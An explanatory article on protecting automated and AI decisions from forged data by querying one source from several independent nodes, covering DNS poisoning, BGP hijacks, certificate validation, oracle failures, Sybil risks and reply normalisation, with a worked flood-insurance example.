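# Querying one data source from several independent nodes to protect AI decisions from forged data

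## How a data request can be answered falsely, and what repeating it from several places does

A computer system can guard against forged data by having several independent machines in different places send the same request to one outside server. The system then acts only on an answer that enough of them receive. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, do this before they issue a certificate. Oracle networks, groups of machines that fetch outside data for programs on a blockchain, also use the method. It matters for AI because AI systems now make payments, buy things and give orders based on data they have fetched themselves. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the method on an AI system's data feed, and most of the evidence comes from certificate authorities and oracle networks.

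The source is the outside server, interface or web page that supplies the data. A node is a machine that queries the source and reports the reply. Spoofing means making a node accept a reply that did not come from the real source, or that somebody altered on the way.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) divides an automated decision into what the user wants, a program, and the program's input and output. Spoofing changes the input but not the program, so a model can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan complain in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that in AI agents the "observation layer lacks authentication and integrity". Designers of defences for agents sometimes assume this problem won't arise. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system for keeping an agent within the bounds of its user's request,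 assumes that retrieved content arrives untampered and excludes network attacks from its threat model.

An insurer might use an AI system that pays flood claims automatically. The policy pays when a river gauge reports a level above 6.0 m, and the system gets the level from the web interface of the gauge's operator. The river is at 4.1 m, but an attacker with a policy on a riverside shed wants the system to read 6.9 m.

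### Looking up the name

The system identifies the gauge's interface by a domain name. To connect, it needs a numerical address, which the domain name system (DNS) supplies. A small program on the machine, the stub resolver, sends the query to a recursive resolver, which an internet provider, a cloud company or the insurer itself may run. The recursive resolver queries the authoritative name servers, which hold the official records for the domain. It then stores the answer for a fixed time and returns the stored copy to anyone else who looks up the same name.

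DNS cache poisoning plants a false address in that store. Ben-Simhon and Klein (2026), in *DNS Cache Poisoning Like it's 2006*, describe it as a race in which an attacker who cannot see the resolver's traffic forges a reply from the authoritative server and tries to deliver it before the real one arrives. The resolver accepts a reply only if certain details match its question. One is a 16-bit transaction number, which has 65,536 possible values, and before 2008 most resolvers relied on almost nothing else. Resolvers now also vary the port from which they send the question, which raises the number of combinations to up to about four billion. Blind guessing is now unlikely to succeed, but attackers can still get a forged reply accepted by exploiting software faults.

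One such fault became public in October 2025 in BIND 9, the most widely deployed open-source resolver. *CVE-2025-40778* (2025), an advisory from ISC, the consortium that maintains BIND, describes the software as too lenient about the records it accepts. Censys' *October 24 Advisory* (2025) explains that a resolver would store records it had never requested. An attacker who got a forged reply accepted for one name could therefore include a false address for another. Researchers at Tsinghua University had reported the flaw. ISC rated its severity 8.6 out of 10, knew of no attacks that used it, and released corrected versions.

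More flaws of this kind have followed. Ben-Simhon and Klein showed that they could predict both the transaction number and the port in BIND 9, and NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-50252* concerns a leak of the port in Unbound, another common resolver. Developers fixed these too, but it is probably realistic for operators to plan for another.

The number of users who receive a false address depends on where the attacker plants it. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) demonstrates how to poison the stub resolver on a single Ubuntu machine with the help of a malicious application already running there. This misdirects only that machine. A poisoned recursive resolver misdirects everybody who uses it, who may be one office or all the customers of a provider, while everyone else still gets the true address. If the attacker changes the official records, everyone gets the false address. Around the end of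 September 2026, attackers did this to the registries behind .gh, .sl and .as, the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes every domain with one of those endings as at risk.

In targeted spoofing, some requesters get a false reply while others still get the true one, so comparing answers from several places can expose it. If the record at the registry is false, every node gets the same wrong address, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

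Domain owners can also sign their DNS records, using DNSSEC, so that resolvers can detect false ones. On 17 April 2026 an attacker changed the name servers of eth.limo, a cryptocurrency service, but resolvers that check signatures had kept older signed data about the domain. Birge-Lee (2026), in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, says this helped limit the damage. However, according to Ben-Simhon and Klein, most domains are not signed. The code that checks signatures can also fail. NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-44690* describes a flaw in several makers' resolvers that let the holder of one signed domain plant false records for neighbouring domains.

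### Finding the route

A request sent to the right address still has to cross several networks to get there. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver to. The block 162.55.0.0/16 holds 65,536 addresses, and a /24 inside it holds 256 and is called more specific. BGP has no built-in check that a network has the right to announce a block, so an attacker with access to a network's routers can carry out a route hijack by announcing someone else's block and receiving the traffic meant for it.

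If the attacker announces the same address block as the victim, each network that receives both announcements chooses between the two routes based on path length and its own commercial preferences. Networks tend to choose the route to whichever of the two is closer, so the hijack diverts traffic from only part of the internet.

Announcing a more specific block does much more damage, because routers always use the most specific block that matches an address, before they compare anything else. If the victim announces a /16 and the attacker announces a /24 inside it, routers that receive both send traffic for the /24's addresses to the attacker. *Estimating the Impact of BGP Prefix Hijacking* (2021) describes such a hijack as reaching the whole internet unless someone filters it out.

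On 28 August 2026, the network of a Romanian hosting company began to announce a route to 162.55.80.0/24, a small part of an address block that belongs to the hosting company Hetzner. The update server for Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual machines, was in that range. Virtualizor's own report, *Security Incident* (2026), reconstructs events from the routing tables of 368 monitored networks. While the false route was up, typically about 72% of them were sending this traffic to the attacker. Before Hetzner announced its own /24 route, every network that had a route to the small block had the attacker's. All 368 networks carried the false route at some point, but it kept dropping out, with an eleven-hour lull in the middle, and the average share over the full 33 hours was only about 28%.

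Routes also have signed records, which tie a block to the network entitled to announce it so that other networks can drop conflicting announcements. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) finds these records effective against a hijacker who claims the block in its own name, but less effective against one who lists the victim's network as the route's origin. The August attacker forged the origin this way. Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik points out in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) that Hetzner's signed record also permitted any block size from /16 down to /24. Routers that checked the record therefore accepted the false route as valid. By early September, the record permitted only the /16, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026).

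A hijack usually affects either part of the internet or nearly all of it, but there are exceptions. *Global BGP Attacks that Evade Route Monitoring* (2024) shows how an attacker can attach a tag to a more specific route that stops networks from passing it on. The false route then stays within a few large carriers, where most monitoring misses it, and diverts the traffic they handle. A network can also lose traffic to a hijack without ever receiving the false route. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) documents a case from February 2025 in which one network had only the legitimate /16 in its tables. It passed its traffic to a neighbour that had accepted a false /24, and the neighbour delivered it to the hijacker. An operator inspecting the first network's tables would have found nothing wrong, but a test query sent from inside that network would have reached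 the hijacker's machine. This is a modest argument for querying from many places over watching route announcements alone.

Attackers can combine the two methods. In April 2018 a hijack of the addresses of Amazon's DNS servers produced false lookups for a cryptocurrency site, and thieves took about $152,000, by the figure in Cloudflare's *What is BGP hijacking?*

### What the encrypted connection stops

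So far the attacker has only directed the request to the wrong machine. If the gauge's interface uses TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with https, that machine must also prove its identity. The server presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to the domain name. The client checks the signature, the name and the dates, and the server proves that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then encrypt what they send, and the receiver can detect any change made in transit.

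An attacker who has only poisoned a lookup or hijacked a route cannot deliver the false reading of 6.9 m, because the false server has no acceptable certificate for the gauge's name and the client reports an error. Ipregistry likewise notes that a home-made certificate would have produced only an error in the August hijack. The error still leaves the insurer without a reading, which may suit an attacker who wants to prevent a payment. To force a payment, the attacker needs a wrongly issued certificate, a connection that nobody checks, or control of the server.

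Wrongly issued certificates are the hardest of these to dismiss, since certificate authorities depend on the same lookups and routes as everyone else. An authority typically tests whether an applicant controls a domain by sending it a request and checking for an agreed response. An attacker who diverts the request can supply that response. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018) describes obtaining certificates this way through real hijacks of both kinds, carried out against the researchers' own domain and addresses. The August 2026 attacker did it for gain. A valid certificate covering 26 of the company's domain names appeared in the public logs 33 minutes after the first false announcement, Ipregistry reports, and diverted customers saw no warning. The registry attackers of September 2026 also got certificates, and Google saw no sign that the issuing authorities had done anything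 wrong.

An attacker needs no such skill when the connection is unchecked. Programmers turn off certificate checks for testing and forget to turn them back on, or a service never used TLS. *MCP-38* (2026) is a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It notes that one of the protocol's ways of carrying data over the web does not require clients to validate certificates. The threats it lists include connections over plain HTTP and clients that accept any certificate. Poisoning a DNS lookup is enough to deceive a client that accepts any certificate, and one of the catalogue's attack scenarios pairs a hijacked DNS name with a self-signed certificate.

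An attacker who controls the gauge operator's server can defeat every defense described so far. The attacker can send 6.9 m over a genuine connection, and every node that asks gets the same false figure. This is called source manipulation, and repeating the question does not help against it. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction for oracles, which can ensure that data came from a particular site but not that the site's data is correct.

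The August attack got past TLS, and Virtualizor's update program did not verify a signature on the package itself. If it had checked one with a key it already held, it would have rejected the false update, whatever route the update took. A gauge operator could sign each reading in the same way. An insurer whose source signs its readings has much less need of several nodes, at least for protection against forgery in transit.

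If readings are not signed, a forgery's success depends on which clients the attacker can reach. Any client would accept a wrongly issued certificate, but the attacker can present it only to clients whose lookups or packets are misdirected. A client that checks nothing is safe as long as its traffic reaches the real gauge. In both cases, a client elsewhere may well be receiving the true reply at the same time.

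### Asking from several places

The insurer now sets up seven nodes in different places. Their software accepts any certificate, a fault that nobody has noticed. The attacker has poisoned the resolver that one of the seven uses. A single request then runs as follows.

1. The system sends the query from all n nodes at about the same time, here n = 7. Each node looks up the name, finds its own route and opens its own connection. Six reach the gauge and receive 4.1 m, and the seventh reaches the attacker's server and receives 6.9 m. The seventh is a deceived node, an honest machine that faithfully reports a forged reply. (A dishonest node, whose operator or intruder makes it report something other than what it received, could produce the same false report.)

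2. The system normalises the replies, which means that it removes harmless differences so that it can compare what is left. One node may hand back "4.1", another "4.10 m" and another a whole web page with the time of the request printed on it. After this step there are six copies of 4.1 and one 6.9.

3. The system combines the replies by a rule fixed in advance. Under a k-of-n rule, or quorum, it accepts an answer only if at least k of the n configured nodes report it. With k = 5, it accepts 4.1 m.

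4. The system acts on the accepted answer, or it fails closed: it returns no answer and takes no action. The accepted level is below 6.0 m, so the insurer pays nothing. If two of the six good nodes had been offline, only four would have reported 4.1 m, and the system would have had no answer to act on. It would not have paid then either, though for want of evidence.

If the system had queried only one node, the forged 6.9 m would have triggered a payment. With seven nodes and k = 5, the attacker has to get the same false value into five of them during the same short period. Yuan, Kant and colleagues used this reasoning in *DoX* (2006) to build an early DNS cross-checking system. They observed that cache poisoning is a local attack and is hard to repeat on several servers at once.

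A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Let p be the chance that an attack diverts any one node, and suppose for the moment that each node's luck is independent of the others'. The chance that the attack captures at least k of n nodes is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i nodes out of n. For five of seven, a hijack that captures 20% of the internet succeeds about 0.5% of the time. One that captures half succeeds about 23% of the time. At 72%, the typical share while the August route was up, the figure is about 69%, and the six extra nodes have bought the insurer next to nothing.

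Something close to this last case happened. The authority that issued the August certificate had checked the domain from several locations, but the false route had spread so widely that the result was, in Madory's words, "a quorum entirely controlled by the attacker". Madory thinks a stricter signed record from Hetzner would have limited the spread enough for the same check to work.

The formula overstates the protection because attackers choose their targets and nodes often have more in common than their owners suppose. If all seven of the insurer's nodes send their lookups to one recursive resolver, a single poisoned record can make all seven report 6.9 m, and the system will pay out.

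## Choosing nodes that one attack cannot mislead together

A shared weak point is anything that several nodes depend on and that misleads them together if it fails or an attacker takes it over. One example is a recursive resolver that all seven of the insurer's nodes use.

Nodes are never fully independent in the statistical sense, where one being deceived does not change the chance that another is, because they all query one source over one internet. A more practical test for a k-of-n rule is whether any single attack or fault could give k nodes the same false answer. Operators have to repeat this test for each kind of attack. For example, two nodes that use different resolvers are well protected against being misled together by cache poisoning, but if they share an internet provider, one route hijack could mislead both. If each of seven nodes has a 5% chance of being deceived, the chance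 that five or more are deceived together is about six in a million if the nodes are independent, and 5% if they are always deceived together.

Oracle networks sometimes use "independent" more loosely. Chainlink, which supplies oracle services, promises verification by "multiple independent nodes" in *Consensus Computing in CRE* (2025), meaning that each node carries out the request itself before the network compares the results. This protects a customer against one broken or dishonest machine, but seven nodes that share a data centre and a resolver would also fit the description. The nodes must also run the customer's program identically, so a mistake in that program affects all of them.

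### What nodes can share

Operators can easily share a name-lookup server by accident, and poisoning that server's cache can then mislead every node that uses it. A hosting company's resolver may forward its queries to a large public service, so two nodes with different resolver addresses can still depend on the same service. *The Unintended Consequences of Algorithm Agility in DNSSEC* (2022) gives an idea of how common this is. Of 2,476 resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures, 921 used Google's public service and 276 used Cloudflare's. All of these were open to the same attack, in which someone on the network path weakens the signature check.

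Running a separate resolver on each node removes this dependence. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, does this. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues point out in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that this setup also removes the traffic between a node and a distant resolver, which an attacker could hijack. An attacker can still hijack the resolver's queries to the domain's name servers, because those cross the internet.

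One route hijack can mislead all the nodes that share a network provider. If the provider accepts the false route, it sends every node's traffic to the attacker, even when the nodes are on different continents. Using two providers helps less if both pass their traffic to the same larger carrier.

Nodes at one cloud company may have this problem too, since the company decides how their traffic leaves its network. When Let's Encrypt began checking domains from several places in 2020, all three of its remote nodes ran on Amazon's cloud, The Daily Swig reported. Let's Encrypt planned to move one to Google and one to Microsoft. Cimaszewski and colleagues later found that the best way to add two nodes was to place them with other cloud companies. If all the nodes also share one cloud account, an intruder who steals the administrator's login can change what every node reports without touching a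 route or a DNS record.

Nodes that share an operator can also be compromised together. One team usually sets up all its machines from the same template and updates them with the same tool, so one mistake or stolen key affects them all. A dishonest operator can make every node report false data without having to attack any of them.

Nodes can also share a weak point outside themselves, in the supply of the data. Suppose the insurer stops querying the gauge directly and buys the river level from three weather-data companies. If all three buy it from one reseller, an attacker who gets the reseller to accept a false 6.9 m deceives all three. The insurer then receives the same false figure over three genuine encrypted connections. This looks like source manipulation, although the gauge is working properly and its operator's server is untouched. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of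 a site's pages close to its visitors, can cause the same problem if it stores a false copy.

The nodes' routes all meet near the source's server, however different they are elsewhere. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* discusses a case where an attacker at this point could intercept all traffic to a chat service. Adding more nodes would not have helped, because nodes anywhere in the world would have reached the attacker. The article recommends a DNS record that can restrict who may obtain certificates for a domain. For the insurer, the closest equivalent is a gauge that signs its readings.

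### How an attacker could steer four nodes to one name server

In 2021 Let's Encrypt used four validating nodes, each with its own resolver, and required three of the nodes to get the right answer. A domain normally has several name servers, often on different networks, and each resolver picked one at random. An attacker could not know which node would contact which server, so forging the answers required intercepting several exchanges at once.

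Dai, Shulman and Waidner (2021), in *Let's Downgrade Let's Encrypt*, found a way for an attacker to remove this uncertainty. Resolvers avoid name servers that seem to be failing. If an attacker can make replies from all but one of a domain's servers go missing, the resolvers stop using those servers for about 15 minutes and send every query to the remaining one. The attacker can choose to leave a server whose traffic is easy to hijack. All four nodes then rely on that server, even though they are in four different places.

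This was practical partly because there were only four nodes, always the same and publicly known, so an attacker could prepare each in advance. The nodes also all appeared to run the same resolver program, Unbound. The researchers inferred this by comparing the nodes' queries with the behaviour of five common resolver programs in a laboratory.

The researchers then tested the method on 1,014,056 domains that had received Let's Encrypt certificates on one day in April 2021. They could steer the nodes to a single server for 24.53% of these domains. For 10.6%, about 108,000 domains, that server was also on a network that could be hijacked with a more specific route. The 108,000 count comes from tests on a copy of the Let's Encrypt system with its own certificate authority, and the researchers kept their false routes inside their own network. They obtained a false certificate from Let's Encrypt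 itself only for a domain they owned.

This is weaker evidence against multiple nodes than it may appear. The final hijack used a more specific route, which would probably have deceived most nodes wherever they were. The researchers had removed a second layer of protection, the spread of the domain's own name servers. Shulman also said that the attack was not particularly easy and would probably fail for most domains, according to TechTarget's *Researchers crack new Let's Encrypt validation feature* (2021). Still, a quarter of the domains lost that second layer to an attacker who did not need to be on the path between the nodes and the servers.

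Dai and colleagues recommended choosing the nodes at random from a large set of networks, so that attackers could not prepare for the ones chosen. They also wanted resolvers to keep choosing name servers at random even when some were slow, and expected the extra delay to be small.

The industry adopted only part of the first idea. In December 2021 Wayne Thayer sent the study to the committee that drafts the rules for checking domains. Thayer (2021) wrote in *Multi-perspective Domain Validation Downgrade Attack Paper* that the committee had already discussed DNS hijacking several times "without making much progress on a policy solution". The later rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, provides for checks from several networks. Its stated target is hijacks in which the attacker announces an address block the same size as the victim's, and it lets an authority use the same set of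 nodes for both checks it covers.

In 2024 Let's Encrypt announced that it would check each domain from its main data centre and four remote nodes to protect against BGP attacks. The *Newsletter Archive* of ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, lists two more remote nodes in October 2026. A longer list means an attacker must prepare for more nodes, but not knowing which nodes will be used is a much greater obstacle.

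### Why different software helps less than expected

Since all four nodes ran the same resolver program, an obvious response is to run a different program on each. Engineers tried a similar idea, called N-version programming, decades ago. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

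Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, without working together. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through a million automated tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on substantially more inputs than would be expected if the failures were independent.

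A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Competent programmers who have never spoken to one another can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested one assumption, the statistical independence of failures. Three versions with a vote may still do better than one, but an engineer cannot multiply the versions' separate failure rates and trust the tiny result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes renewed interest in the subject now that language models write programs cheaply. However, versions from one model may well share its mistakes.

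Resolvers from different developers can share a weakness. The programs that Dai and colleagues compared came from different developers and chose name servers differently. Unbound spread its queries evenly among the reasonably fast servers, while BIND sent over 95% of them to the fastest. The programs avoided a failing server for anywhere from under a minute to half an hour. Yet they all sent most of their queries away from servers that stopped answering, and the attack exploits this behavior. The researchers needed only slight changes to make the attack work against other certificate authorities. A signature-checking flaw in 2026 also affected several makers' resolvers at once. Mixing resolver programs probably makes an attacker do more work, and it protects well against a bug in just one of them, but it won't protect against a weakness in their common design.

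Nodes that run identical software can also fail together without an attacker. On 21 July 2025 Let's Encrypt upgraded the operating system on the last of four resolvers in a cluster. The upgrade appeared to succeed, but all four resolvers stopped answering queries for outside names. Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) records a disruption of nearly eight hours, though some customers regained partial service after about two and a half. The failure came only with the last upgrade, so the precaution of upgrading one machine at a time did not reveal the problem early enough. The system stopped without giving anyone a false answer.

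### Old price software on Terra Classic

The cryptocurrency Luna collapsed in May 2022. Its developers launched a new blockchain, whose coin took over the name LUNA. The old chain became Terra Classic, and its nearly worthless coin became LUNC. Mirror Protocol, a financial service on the old chain, let users borrow against LUNC. It took the coin's price from the chain's validators, the machines that maintain the blockchain and that also acted as its oracle network.

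Some validators had not updated their price software after the split, so they kept reporting the price of LUNA, which was now a different coin. CertiK's *Mirror Protocol Exploited Due to Incorrect Oracle Price* describes a validator that reported a price of about $10 for LUNC, about 100,000 times its true price of $0.0001. In CertiK's example, a user who wants to borrow $10,000 must put up $20,000 in collateral. That takes 200 million LUNC at the true price, but only 2,000 LUNC, worth 20 cents, at the false one.

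Attackers noticed, and The Record's *Mirror Protocol suffers $2 million exploit after $90 million stolen in October* reports that they could borrow more than $1 million against $1,000 in collateral. Accounts differ on how many validators were running the outdated version. In The Block's *Mirror Protocol suffers new exploit and could be drained in hours*, Todd Garrison, whose company runs validators, says a majority were, while CertiK writes only of "some". The wrong price prevailed, which fits Garrison's account better.

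The validators honestly reported the real price of the wrong coin, and nobody had forged a reply or broken into a node. Spreading the validators across different operators, clouds and networks would not have helped while so many of them ran the same old program. A k-of-n rule would also have accepted the price if at least k of the n nodes were out of date.

### Nodes that count more than once

The nodes discussed so far each query the source themselves. An insurer that pays outside operators for every answer cannot assume this. Querying a source costs money, especially if the source charges for access, and an operator can avoid that cost by waiting for another node to publish an answer and copying it. If a deceived node publishes first and four others copy it, five of the seven nodes report the false value of 6.9 m, although the attacker has misled only one.

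A commit-then-reveal scheme prevents this kind of copying. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the text.

1. Each node fetches the value v and picks a long random number r. It publishes the fingerprint c = H(v, r, node's name) and keeps v and r to itself.

2. The system waits until a deadline and then accepts no more fingerprints.

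3. Each node publishes v and r. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and reject a node whose numbers do not match it.

A node must therefore settle on its answer before it can see anyone else's. The hash includes a random number, r, because there may be few possible answers. If the gauge reports tenths of a metre from 0 to 10, there are only 101, and without r a copier could hash every one and see which matched. The hash also includes the node's name, because otherwise a lazy operator could copy another node's hash and then copy its answer and r when they are revealed.

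The scheme adds a round of messages, which causes some delay. A node can refuse to reveal its answer after seeing the others, and the system should then count that answer as missing. Operators can still copy one another by sharing answers privately, and nodes that all buy their data from one reseller will agree even if they follow the scheme carefully.

A harder problem is the Sybil attack, in which one party runs many nodes under different names. Someone who secretly owns five of the insurer's seven nodes can decide the answer alone, even with commit-then-reveal. The insurer can demand contracts with identified companies, or require operators to put down a deposit for each node, which they lose if it reports falsely. Deposits make extra names expensive, but they don't show who is behind them, and an attacker who expects a large enough payout may willingly lose the money. Contracts give better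 evidence of ownership, but they keep the group small and its members easy to find.

### Drawing nodes at random from the Tor network

Dai and colleagues had warned about using a small group of known nodes. In *Crowdsourced Distributed Domain Validation*, Frieß, Schulmann and Waidner (2024) agree that nodes should be widely spread and unpredictable, but add that this is expensive for anyone who has to own all the machines. In *ValidaTor* (2025), the same researchers describe a system that uses existing machines instead. It checks domains through randomly chosen exits of Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through a series of relays. The exit is the last relay in the series and the one that contacts the website.

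An attacker cannot prepare the nodes in advance without knowing which exits the system will pick. The researchers report that ValidaTor can handle as many checks as a commercial certificate authority, and they think it could grow to roughly the volume of Let's Encrypt using about 0.1% of Tor's bandwidth. They also compared how many networks are in a position to obtain a false certificate by attacking routes. Using Tor exits cut that number by up to 27% relative to Let's Encrypt, which is a useful gain but leaves most of those networks able to attack.

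Tor's relays belong to other people, some of whom may be hostile. Frieß and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the exits were malicious and working together, they would subvert a check at most 1% of the time. If an attacker can request repeated checks, each with newly drawn exits, a 1% chance per check becomes about a 63% chance of subverting at least one in a hundred. Cimaszewski and colleagues assume that attackers can retry, because Let's Encrypt limits attempts per account and anyone can open several accounts. A system that draws its nodes at random therefore needs a limit on repeated draws that an attacker cannot avoid by opening another account.

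It is also hard to tell whether one party has reached a quarter. After a suspected Sybil attack on Tor in November 2025, volunteers asked relay operators to prove who they were by listing their relays on their own web domains. About 3,000 of 10,000 relays had passed, according to a message in the tor-relays mailing list's *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20* (2025). Many of the failures looked like honest mistakes. For example, all 74 of one operator's relays failed because its domain name did not resolve. Passing shows only that the relays on a list have one owner, so an attacker can still register two domains and look like two people.

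Tor also has a shared weak point. Nine servers, the directory authorities, maintain the list of relays from which everyone chooses. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how flooding attacks on the system that produces this list can disable the network. A validator that relied entirely on Tor would then have no nodes. Worse, an attacker who controlled enough of the nine servers could decide which relays appear on the list. Random Tor exits therefore seem better suited to supplementing a fixed group of nodes than to replacing it.

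### A checklist for auditing independence

The numbers below assume the insurer's rule of five out of seven.

1. **Make a table of dependencies.** Give each node a row. Record its resolver, resolver software and version, operating system, network provider, cloud company and account, operator, owner, and supplier of the data.

2. **Count the repeats in each column.** An entry that five nodes share can produce a false answer by itself. An entry that three nodes share can prevent any answer, because only four nodes remain if it fails.

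3. **Find out which resolver each node really uses.** Set up a test domain, look it up from every node, and see which machines contact the domain's name server. The settings on the node may show only the first link in a chain.

4. **Trace the routes.** Run a route trace from each node to the source and to each of the source's name servers, and mark where the paths meet. Repeat this from time to time, because routes change.

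5. **Examine the source's side.** Count its name servers and the networks they are on, and check whether it signs its DNS records and its data. If all its name servers are on one network, an attacker has no need to steer the nodes towards one of them.

6. **Follow the data back to the instrument.** Ask each supplier where it gets its figures. Then compare old records: two feeds that freeze at the same minute or repeat the same odd error probably have a common origin.

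7. **List everyone who can change several nodes at once.** Include administrators, automatic update services and anyone who holds a shared key. Keep a few nodes on the previous software version until the new one has run for a while, but set a date after which the system ignores outdated nodes. Terra Classic needed the second precaution.

8. **Check who owns the nodes and how they publish.** Look for common owners, payment accounts and contact details behind different names. If nodes can see one another's answers before they send their own, introduce commit-then-reveal.

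9. **Break something on purpose.** In a test system, plant a false record in one resolver or feed a false value to one supplier, and count how many nodes repeat it. If the table predicted one and three change their answer, the table is missing an entry.

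## Telling a forged reply from ordinary variation

Seven nodes that share no weak point can still get seven different replies from an honest source. A benign disagreement is a difference between replies that no attacker caused, and such disagreements are almost certainly far more common on the open web than spoofing. A system that treats every difference as an attack will rarely have an answer to act on, but if it ignores too many differences, it may accept a forgery.

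### Why honest replies differ

Servers add something new to almost every reply. A web reply starts with headers, lines of information for the receiving program, which commonly include the time, a cookie and a tracking number. The body may also contain a request number or the address of the machine that sent the query. Some servers send the same fields in a different order each time, which doesn't affect a program that reads them by name but causes a mismatch in a byte-by-byte comparison.

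The value can also change while the nodes are querying it. Suppose the gauge publishes a new level every 15 minutes and the nodes send the insurer's queries right at 09:00. Three nodes receive the 08:45 level of 4.1 m, and four receive the 09:00 level of 4.2 m. Neither level gets the five reports the rule requires, so the system has no answer even though all seven replies are true. The nodes can avoid this by requesting the level for a stated time instead of the latest level.

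Revisions are harder to avoid. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes river levels online, and its *Source code for dataretrieval.waterdata.api* describes each record as either approved or provisional. Provisional records may still change. USGS also warns that its most recent data are provisional and have a small chance of being incorrect. An insurer that pays soon after a flood will nearly always use provisional data, and two honest nodes that query a few minutes apart may report different levels for the same moment.

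Large sites answer from servers in several regions, and a server that is slow to update may return an older value than the others. Ordinary web pages vary the most. They rotate headlines and advertisements, adapt to the visitor's country, and may show some visitors an experimental layout. A node in Frankfurt could receive a German page that gives the river level as 4,1 m instead of 4.1 m.

### Cleaning two gauge replies

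The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, has to deal with such differences whenever one of its programs fetches data from the web. A group of machines, typically 13, runs each program, and every machine keeps its own copy, or replica. The Internet Computer's *HTTPS outcalls* describes what happens when a program requests a web address:

1. Every replica sends the same request to the server, within milliseconds of the others.
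2. Each replica receives its own reply.
3. Each replica runs a transform function on its reply. This is a short piece of code, written by the program's developer, that removes harmless differences.
4. The replicas compare the cleaned replies, and the program receives the result if at least two thirds of them match.

The insurer's nodes could work in the same way. Suppose one of them receives this reply from the gauge:

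```
Date: Tue, 01 Dec 2026 09:02:11 GMT
Set-Cookie: visit=8f21

{"station": "Mill Bridge", "measured": "2026-12-01 08:45 UTC",
 "level": "4.10", "unit": "m", "request": "a91c"}
```

Another node receives this:

```
Date: Tue, 01 Dec 2026 09:02:12 GMT
Set-Cookie: visit=c07d

{"request": "77e0", "unit": "m", "level": "4.1",
 "measured": "2026-12-01 08:45 UTC", "station": "Mill Bridge"}
```

Both replies are honest and give the same level, but they differ in the time, cookie, request number, field order and number of decimal places.

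One way to clean the replies is to strip out the parts that vary. The transform function deletes the headers and the request number and sorts the remaining fields alphabetically. In this example it also has to convert the levels to numbers, because both replies give the level as text (USGS sends its values as text too), and "4.10" and "4.1" are different as text.

The alternative is to extract the fields that matter and discard everything else. Both replies then become:

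```
Mill Bridge, 2026-12-01 08:45 UTC, 4.1 m
```

The Internet Computer's documentation recommends extraction wherever possible because it is simpler and less likely to miss something that varies. Extraction will also keep working if the gauge's operator adds a field with the name of the server that answered, whereas stripping will fail until somebody updates the function.

But extraction can discard too much. Suppose the function keeps only the number, and the operator switches from metres to feet. The river has not risen, but all seven nodes now report 13.5, which is above 6.0, so the insurer pays. The station and time matter too, because without them a reading from another gauge or from last winter's flood could be mistaken for a current one from the right gauge. USGS records can also note that ice may have affected the sensor or that the value is an estimate, which an insurer would presumably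 want to know before paying.

Rounding removes most small differences between replies, but it can also widen them. For example, 4.149 and 4.151 become 4.1 and 4.2 when rounded to one decimal place. For data that change too fast for the replies to match, such as live prices, the Internet Computer has a flexible mode that gives the program each reply separately.

The system must then act only on the cleaned reply. With a language model, a developer could easily break this rule by comparing only the levels and then giving the model one node's full page to read. An attacker who had deceived that node could leave the level at 4.1 m and change anything else on the page, and the comparison would not detect the change.

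Every node runs the same transform function, so a mistake in it affects them all. Local testing may not catch the mistake, because the Internet Computer runs only one node on a developer's own computer and there is no other reply to compare. A faulty function fails only when several real nodes run it, with an error that they could not reach consensus. The Internet Computer's developer guide lists differing headers, field order and timestamps in the body as the usual causes.

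### Names with different addresses in different regions

A transform function cannot help when two correct replies differ in substance. This happens with name lookups, because a domain may have one address for visitors in Europe and another for visitors in Asia. Two systems from 2006, DoX and ConfiDNS, appear to have been the first to cross-check lookups between peers, and both had to allow for these differences.

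In DoX, a system Yuan and colleagues designed against cache poisoning, each peer remembers the last address it verified for a name.

1. The peer looks up the name. If the address has not changed since the last check, the peer accepts it.
2. If the address is new, the peer sends both the old and the new address to several other peers and waits for the first few responses.
3. If none of them disagrees, the peer accepts the new address.
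4. If any of them disagrees, the peer queries the domain's authoritative server directly. A different answer from that server means that somebody has poisoned the peer's record. If the answer matches and enough peers agree, the peer accepts the address. Otherwise it raises a warning.

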